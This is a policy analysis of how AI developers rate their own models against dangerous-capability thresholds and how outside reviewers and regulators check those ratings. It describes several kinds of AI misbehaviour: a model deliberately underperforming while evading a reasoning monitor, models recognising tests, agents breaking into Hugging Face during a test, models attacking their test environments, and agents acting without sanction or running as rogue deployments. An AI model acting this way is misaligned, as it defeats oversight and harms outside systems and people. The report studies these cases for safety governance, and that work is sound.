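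There is little evidence for this benefit. Authors wrote the statements after finishing the research, and few described changing anything as a result. In the iGEM study, answering structured questions about misuse also did not change students' average risk ratings. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, call the conference requirements worthwhile but argue that they come too late, after researchers have settled on their data and models. They set up a review board at Stanford University to start the discussion near the beginning of a project. Writing a statement in 2020 may still have led some authors to choose a different project in 2021, but finding out would require following the same researchers over time.

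Ethics reviewers' comments had more visible effects. Authors responded to 56 of the 96 public ethics reviews and were always willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. All eight papers conditionally accepted in 2021 eventually met their conditions. But these authors were still hoping for acceptance, so they had good reason to agree. Most suggestions were also modest, and two-thirds of the reviews asked for additional text.

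An author who thought hard about a danger might also have had reason not to write it down. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. The flags probably didn't cause most of this difference, since reviewers sometimes flagged papers they disliked for other reasons. But an author who saw the two figures could reasonably decide not to mention a danger that reviewers might otherwise miss.

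Most machine learning papers pose no specific hazard, which is a better defence of short statements. In the experiment with two committees, about four-fifths of papers had nothing to flag even under the higher estimate, which counts every false alarm as a real problem. ICML's stock sentence is therefore probably honest for most authors who use it, and forcing them to write more would mainly produce padding.

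An author with a hazardous paper can use the same stock sentence, and nobody routinely checks it. If 8% of papers had a problem that a good reviewer would flag, and authors used the sentence regardless, a random sample of 100 papers containing it should include about eight with such a problem. A conference that recruits thousands of reviewers every year could easily review 100 papers.

Conferences could also ask narrower questions, such as whether a paper uses a withdrawn dataset. Since 2022 NeurIPS has given authors and reviewers a list of these datasets. An author can easily check a dataset against the list, and the organisers can verify the answer by searching the paper.

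## How AI developers judge whether their own models cross capability thresholds

Leading AI companies now describe a new model's dangers in a system card, a report much longer than an impact statement, which they publish around the time they release the model. The card includes the company's judgments on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow written frameworks to reach these judgments, but they still have to make choices at every step.

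### From a written threshold to a verdict

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as ability that could create new ones. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, while a Critical one could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and, for a Critical model, during development too.

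Words like "meaningfully" leave a lot of room for judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, calls the High threshold for cyberattacks vague. It also objects that a model must automate parts of an attack to meet the threshold, even though AI might make human hackers far more effective well before that.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds to detect when a model is approaching a critical level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, so the company began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

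Capability thresholds describe real-world harm, which nobody can safely test, so developers use proxy tests. OpenAI thinks hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of four written tests of that skill for a model released in September 2026.

| Test | Cut-off for High | Source of the cut-off | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
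|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108) | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten lab knowledge (60) | 80% | Experts' most common answer to each question | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156) | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

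OpenAI counts three of the four results as above the cut-off. On the test of unwritten knowledge, that classification depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. The model is trained not to answer some dangerous questions, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, which adds the equivalent of 16 questions out of 60 on this test. This is a sensible way to get an upper limit, but the model would probably have got some of the 16 wrong.

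The cut-offs are only "indicative", so passing them doesn't prove that a model has crossed the threshold. They also compare the model with experts, while the threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help. A novice who gets excellent written advice may still fail in the laboratory. OpenAI decided to treat GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and said that laboratory studies with human participants might eventually change that classification.

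### Getting a model to show what it can do

A test measures only what the model does under the test's conditions. Developers therefore try different prompts and give the model extra tools, which is called elicitation. They may also test a version trained to refuse much less, as OpenAI did for its Critical biology tests. OpenAI calls all its results a lower bound, because more training, longer runs or better tools might bring out abilities that its staff did not see. Each developer decides how much effort to spend on elicitation, and a developer in a hurry will tend to find less.

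A model could also underperform on purpose. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions the model had failed on purpose. For the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. The model was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it underperforms of its own accord. Models also increasingly recognise tests, which weakens any negative result. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review of the system card, raises this problem about the card's reassuring alignment results.

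Company insiders decide what the results mean. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes a recommendation, and top management makes the final decision. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the decision. The public sees the decision and much of the evidence, but not all of it. For example, the safeguards section of the GPT-6 Astra card summarizes an internal report and leaves out details an attacker could use.

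### When a developer can't rule a threshold out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it had not concluded that the model needed them. The threshold for requiring them was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, participants who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any previous model crossed the threshold, but decided that it could not do so for Claude Opus 4.

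An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* favoured caution when a model was near a capability threshold. The company could keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model closer to them would get stronger safeguards by default. Anthropic still had to decide how far was far enough, but misjudging a borderline model would most likely lead to unnecessary safeguards.

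OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology without claiming to know that it was, and did the same for GPT-5 the following month. OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to a copy of the wording on ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to companies' documents.

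These are flags in the sense used for biology, and the companies raised them knowing they might be false alarms. American universities had much less reason to do this in June 2025, when a laboratory could lose its funding for reporting a doubtful project to NIH. A developer that reports a doubtful model has to add safeguards, but it can still sell the model. Adding safeguards also takes less work after the first time, as when OpenAI could apply much of its work on biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent to GPT-5.

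A precautionary rating leaves open, perhaps for good, whether the model has actually crossed the threshold. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, it admitted that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies didn't help much, because newer models were out by the time the studies finished.

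The rewrite also changed the purpose of thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The 2026 version no longer makes that promise in the same form. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company instead publishes risk reports, some of which go to outside reviewers. Anthropic now has more room to explain complicated cases, but outsiders have a harder time identifying a limit that the company has crossed.

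### Asking the staff

To judge whether its models can automate AI research, Anthropic has relied partly on the opinions of its own employees. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so well on most of the automated tests that the company could no longer use them to rule this out. Anthropic therefore surveyed 16 employees. None believed that the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. The company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

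It made sense to ask these people, because they used the model every day for the work in question and would notice failures that a benchmark misses. Their answers were unanimous, whereas the dual-use experts in the iGEM study disagreed widely about how common dangerous research is. The question's narrow wording probably helped, because it's much easier to say whether a model could replace a junior colleague than whether a field is dangerous.

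But 16 people is a small sample. If one in ten of the relevant staff thought the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). The survey is decent evidence that this view was uncommon at Anthropic, but weaker evidence that hardly anyone held it.

The wording also set a high bar. A model could do nearly all of a junior researcher's work and still not be a drop-in replacement, because someone has to check its results or tell it when to change course. The same staff's median estimate was that the model had doubled their productivity. If the worry is that AI research will outpace efforts to make it safe, a doubling matters even if the model can't yet replace any junior researcher.

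Employees of an AI company also have an interest in the answer, since many own shares and a "yes" could bring expensive new obligations. It's hard to say how much this affected them. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, which could make them more likely to say yes. As a precaution, the company published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users or developers, the kind of analysis the higher threshold would have required.

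### GPT-6 Astra and the first Critical rating

OpenAI's newest judgments about one of its models changed in less than a month. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which was still unreleased. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold. It released Astra two days later.

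A model is Critical in this area if it can find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's standard tests were of limited use here. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 flaws in a JavaScript engine into attacks. But the flaws were already public, and in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and then used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore made a new version from 20 more recently published flaws. The model again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

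The more convincing evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal, the source code and some common tools, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours it had broken into a widely used browser, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took the model another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

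OpenAI could have argued for a High rating on the grounds that two targets are not "many", or that Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests. It chose the stricter reading, which is some evidence that it doesn't always resolve doubt in its own favour. However, a more lenient reading would have been awkward a few weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

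OpenAI released Astra even though it rated the model Critical. Under its framework, a Critical model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company announced on the same day that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. A developer therefore judges both whether its model crosses the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the second judgment has more effect on whether the model is released.

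The rule for Critical models requires stronger safeguards during development, but OpenAI could only find out that Astra might be Critical by developing and testing it. Rewording the rule would not fix this problem. On August 7, OpenAI had to pause the work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security rules, but people had already been working with the model under weaker rules.

### The verdicts on biology and AI research

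OpenAI also had to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold in biology. It introduced three new tests based on unpublished laboratory data and kept one older test. The model missed all four cut-offs, mostly by a wide margin. In one test, it had to predict how well certain bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of different mammals, and its best score was 0.45 against a cut-off of 0.75.

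OpenAI admits that setting these cut-offs was difficult. For the three new tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. But the results were not close, and moderately lower cut-offs would have led to the same verdict. OpenAI also ran the coronavirus test and one other new test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already rated. That model scored well below the cut-offs too, so its earlier rating holds up, at least on these tests.

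The tests that OpenAI is retiring are less reassuring. In one, a model had to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Even the version of GPT-6 Astra trained not to refuse scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor. That looks more like a fault in the test than a real loss of knowledge. OpenAI also found that some trial versions of the model had inferred from the name of a computer setting that each set had one correct answer.

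Another discarded test, relevant to AI self-improvement, included some problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. OpenAI discovered this only on later review. Such a mistake makes a model look less capable than it is, so the developer is more likely to conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold. The scores would look normal to anyone who didn't check each problem.

In September OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The framework defines High in this area as an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One of the five tests used 41 bugs from the company's research, each of which had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra solved 78%, or about 32 of them, which was below the cut-off. Each bug is worth about 2.4 percentage points,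 so one or two bugs can decide the result for a model close to the cut-off.

Eleven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It rated Astra High in AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI for admitting this but doubts that its precautions would be enough if it mattered most. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but Sol stayed below High in self-improvement.

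OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first "externally released" model at the High level, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier. If one did, the company's researchers could have been using it for some time before the public heard of any High rating. In this area, unlike the others, use inside the company is the main concern.

The table puts the main judgments side by side.

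| Model | Threshold | Main evidence | Verdict | What the company did when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Helping people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction | Knowledge tests and a planning trial | Could not rule it out | Added the stronger safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High, biology | No definitive evidence | Treated as High | Added the stronger safeguards |
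| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Fully automating an entry-level researcher | Survey of 16 staff | Not reached | Published a report on sabotage risk |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical, cybersecurity | Attacks on a real browser and operating system | Reached | Applied stricter controls from August 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | High, biology | Above three of four cut-offs | Treated as High | Kept the High safeguards |
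| GPT-6 Astra | Critical, biology | Below all four cut-offs | Not reached | Kept the High safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | High, AI self-improvement | Below the cut-off for fixing research bugs | Not reached | Gave no precautionary rating |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | High, AI self-improvement | Tests of AI research skills | Reached | Did not need a default |

In biology and cybersecurity, both companies treated a threshold as crossed when they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed it. Anthropic's tests could no longer rule this out for AI research either, but there the company relied on its staff's opinions to decide. One possible reason is that nobody agrees on what to do about a model that speeds up research, whereas a filter for questions about pathogens is fairly easy to imagine. Another possible reason is that these companies want faster research.

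### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The break-in is the closest thing so far to a real-world check on a developer's rating of its own models' cyber capabilities.

OpenAI had not obviously underrated its models. That February, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. In March, it introduced the same level of protection for a general-purpose model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In the month of the break-in, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three models in the company's newest family High. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

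The event does not seem to have changed the rating of any existing model. On August 7 OpenAI still described GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical based on tests of Astra itself, which the company says was not involved in the event. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, better isolation of the company's test systems and wider monitoring. The company also plans to revise the framework, but the paper doesn't mention re-rating any older model.

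Leaving the ratings unchanged is defensible under the framework's wording, because one successful break-in doesn't prove that a model can find new flaws in "many" hardened critical systems. The other condition for Critical is harder to dismiss, since it covers new attack strategies against hardened targets, and nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. The framework leaves it to OpenAI to decide questions such as whether Hugging Face's systems counted as "hardened".

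A more serious problem is that the rating measured how much damage a model could do, mostly in the hands of a malicious user, and not whether the model would attack somebody without being told to. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test for this. It gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test that the agents had been taking, and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI could have run such a test before July, but no threshold required it.

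The High rating required OpenAI to have safeguards before releasing a model, but the agents broke in while taking a test inside the company, which that requirement did not cover. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. A Critical rating would have required protection during development as well, so the choice between the two ratings mattered here even if High was correct.

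A biologist can fill in a form about an experiment without risk of infecting anyone, but a developer testing how well a model attacks computers has to let it attack something, often with its safeguards switched off. The assessment itself can therefore be dangerous, as it was in July. OpenAI has since used a version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout each run.

The break-in shows that a model can have a reasonable rating and still cause a serious incident because nobody had asked the right question about it. It is only one event, so we can't infer from it how often developers underrate their models.

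### How this differs from biology

An AI developer has far fewer things to judge than a biology funder, since a leading company releases perhaps a dozen important models a year. It can test every model in every area, so it never has to rely on someone noticing that a model might need review. Most biological hazards are probably missed because no one notices them, but AI threshold judgments almost never fail that way.

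A developer can also repeat its tests on each new model, whereas a virologist has to predict what an experiment will produce, often before anyone has tried anything similar. On one internal OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol broke into 1 of 22 targets and GPT-6 Astra broke into 10. A trend like this is useful even if no single cut-off is right. However, tests eventually stop being useful, and whenever a developer replaces one, part of the trend is lost.

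AI developers publish their verdicts, including the negative ones, whereas most such verdicts in American biology are not public. In September, for example, OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be below the High threshold for self-improvement, and anyone can compare that with the November verdict on its successor.

OpenAI's leading models now routinely get a High or Critical rating in at least two areas, so a low number of flags is no longer the main worry. The remaining doubts are about what a flag doesn't settle, such as whether the threshold is in the right place, whether the verdict came early enough, and whether the safeguards are effective.

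AI developers also have far more money at stake than a researcher who might lose a grant. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks and estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company in a close race has a strong reason to avoid such delays and expenses. But a Critical rating also advertises a model's abilities, unlike a form sent to a biosafety committee, so commercial pressure may not always push the rating down. It probably does more to weaken the judgment that the safeguards are sufficient, because that judgment determines whether the company can sell the model.

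### Why developers judge their own models

Developers justify judging their own models partly by their greater access. They have the unreleased versions of a model, including those trained not to refuse, and they know how it was built and which tools most improve its performance. They can also start testing during training. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra within a day of forming them, after tests over the previous few days. An outsider who received the model only shortly before release could not have done that.

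Secrecy is another reason developers judge their own models. Some tests use unpublished data or describe ways to make a weapon, and a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are valuable to thieves. OpenAI also withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra had broken into, because their makers might not have fixed the flaws yet. Giving more people access to such information would make leaks more likely.

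These are good arguments for having the developer run the tests, but weaker ones for letting it choose the cut-offs, interpret the results and decide whether its own safeguards are enough, because none of those tasks requires special access to the model once the tests have been run. OpenAI already asks outside experts for advice on some cut-offs, and it could let them set the cut-offs before its staff see any scores.

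The companies can also point out that they began voluntarily. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, well before its models had abilities at this level, and describes it as a guide for spotting progress and planning a response. Nobody else could do the job at that time. The same was true when biologists agreed in the early 2000s to watch for dangerous papers, but their arrangement lasted much longer than the circumstances that justified it.

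## Outside checks on AI developers' threshold judgments

Outsiders have examined only a few of these judgments, usually after the company had released the model. No reviewer with access to a company's private evidence seems to have publicly concluded that the company wrongly cleared a model. But reviewers have judged the evidence for a verdict weak, even though they agreed with the verdict, and critics have accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of misapplying their own rules.

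### What outsiders get to see

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the government. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have renegotiated similar agreements from 2024. All five companies take part voluntarily.

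The government can influence a release without publishing an assessment. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners because US officials had asked it to. Their request changed the release more directly than any published review has, but the public can't tell from it whether the officials agreed with OpenAI's ratings.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published more of its results. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer version. AISI found that this model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded its earlier trends in cyber ability. However, its test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Tests like these can't establish whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold,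 which concerns hardened targets.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had the deepest publicly described access to AI developers' systems. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish, but any company could have withdrawn silently from the exercise before approving the use of its private information. Companies could also redact or anonymise details about themselves. METR admits that it needs good relations with these companies, and that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

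In that exercise METR assessed risk itself instead of reviewing each company's threshold judgments. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it hard to shut down. The risk of a rogue deployment was closer to what went wrong at Hugging Face four months later than any of OpenAI's thresholds were. Outsiders can therefore help by asking different questions as well as by checking the developer's answers.

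Outside testing has dangers of its own. In July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes "sustained, unsanctioned action" by agents against real people and organisations. In another case, a mistake by the security firm Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A tester might also be easier to steal from than the developer. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) has matched kinds of access with the security risks they create, which should help developers avoid treating access as all or nothing.

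### Where the verdicts agreed and differed

The table lists the main cases in which an outsider publicly assessed a developer's judgment about a threshold or the safeguards it calls for.

| Company's judgment | Who checked it | What they had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose very little risk of sabotage (2025) | METR | Unredacted report | Agreed |
| Claude Opus 4.6: risk of sabotage (February 2026) | METR | Unredacted report | Disagreed mainly about the alignment tests |
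| Claude Opus 4.6 can't automate AI research (February 2026) | METR | Report, survey questions and some internal data | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| GPT-5.3-Codex needs no extra safeguards against misalignment (February 2026) | The Midas Project | Public documents | Disagreed |
| OpenAI's models were below Critical in cybersecurity at the time of the break-in (July 2026) | The Midas Project and Encode AI | Public documents | Disagreed |

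The first of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), also covered Anthropic's redactions from the public version and found them justified on balance. METR (2026) was less satisfied with the reasoning in the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to detect a model with goals its developers didn't intend.

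The most detailed check concerned the staff survey behind Anthropic's verdict that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that the 16 employees agreed less than Anthropic's summary suggested. When asked about the prospect of such automation within three months, five at first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic then contacted these five and reported that they either had a different or easier threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

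Anthropic counted one of the five as a "no", though this person never directly answered the question. METR (2026) considered that a significant error and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Still, some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, and Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk.

Even the answer "unlikely" ruled out little, because it was the lowest option on the form and covered any chance below 50%. An employee who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior colleague would have picked it. A heading in the survey referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low answer. METR also objected that AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it.

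METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported such automation. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence. Anthropic was probably right, but it made its decision before those months of public use, so it had less reason to be confident than its report suggested.

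### Complaints about OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at this level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

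Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI pointed to a clarification in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, under which a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI did not think this model had the second ability. It published the clarification along with the model, so nobody outside could have checked the release against the rule beforehand, even though OpenAI may have meant this from the start.

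The second dispute followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that it looked "awfully like" the internal model involved had met the Critical criteria. The founder of the Midas Project reached the same conclusion from "a plain reading" of the framework. OpenAI kept its High rating for GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework's wording can be read to allow that rating, and the critics had not tested any of the models. OpenAI could have answered them by comparing the break-in with each part of the Critical definition, but it doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

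Critics have complained that Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview's risks too late. Anthropic's policy required it to publish such a discussion when it publicly deployed a much more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant new risks. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and published the discussion on April 7, when it announced the model. By then, several outside companies had been using it for weeks. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* calls this outside access a probable breach of the policy and says it is unclear whether Anthropic missed the 30-day deadline for internal models.

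The internal deadline is unclear because the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, and the policy set no date for that. The July 2026 version still counts from the determination, so a company that takes longer to judge its model can also tell the public later.

Developers can also change a threshold, which makes verdicts hard to compare. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said in August that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The same evidence could have led to the opposite verdict under the old wording, though the new wording may describe the danger better.

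These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often developers get a judgment wrong. All three METR reviews in the table concern Anthropic, which invited them, and a company that invites criticism is probably more careful than average. Critics who use only public documents can find a broken promise, but they are unlikely to discover that a model can do more than its developer thinks.

### What the rules require

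By December 2025, 12 companies had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies wrote the first of these policies voluntarily, but European and Californian rules now make some of their contents mandatory.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must define levels of risk, test its model against them, and report the results to the European Commission's AI Office. It must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. The developer still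 sets the risk levels and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, so it could challenge a developer's threshold judgment with its own evidence. It can also restrict the model's sale and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't appear to have published any such evaluation yet.

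California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by truthfully stating that none were. The law bans misleading statements about compliance, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

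A company that violates its own framework can also violate the California law, so disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex can have legal consequences. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

The US accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The original text had no deadlines, but in early December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

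- By December 31, 2026, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors' work has no deadline. None of the listed commitments mentions threshold judgments, so a company could hire an auditor on time and have it check only whether staff followed procedures. Britain's tests are voluntary too, and as of August 2026 the government had not announced plans to make them mandatory.

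Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to cross its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to assess the risk. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. If Anthropic wrongly judges that a model is below the threshold, the policy doesn't require a review. The US biology policy of 2026 does allow random audits of negative judgments.

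The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can ask for a review at any time. It had not requested one for the August 2026 risk report, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggests that it should at least do so for the next one. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require leading developers to use external evaluators. The company may be asking governments for more than it has promised to do alone because a law would also bind its competitors.

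### Six ways to improve the check

METR's objections to the staff survey show why a developer could benefit from letting an outside assessor see the evidence before it reaches a verdict. Anthropic could have reworded a heading or added a lower answer option in a few minutes before sending the survey out. Time is the main obstacle. METR received the private material on March 6 and delivered its final review on April 27, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only four weeks after it first suspected a Critical rating. Assessors would probably need access throughout development to keep up. Expertise is also scarce, and METR didn't feel qualified to judge whether AI research is a good early warning for dangerous research in other fields. Payment is another problem because companies hire their own auditors under the US accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though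 her firm sells this kind of service and would benefit from an accreditation rule. Under its July policy, Anthropic won't use reviewers who depend entirely on companies like itself for their income, and the Trust must approve its choice.

Developers can treat a model as having crossed a threshold until tests rule that out. They have already done this for several models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, so the approach is practical. It also gives them a reason to test properly, because they have to pay for good tests before they can drop a safeguard. If a model instead counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, a developer can benefit from testing it less. AISI has warned that cheap tests understate cyber risk and that the most informative ones may be expensive (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). The drawback of assuming the threshold has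 been crossed is more false alarms, which lead to filters that obstruct harmless biologists and people defending computer networks. Someone also has to define "ruled out", since a survey whose lowest answer includes a 49% chance can hardly rule anything out.

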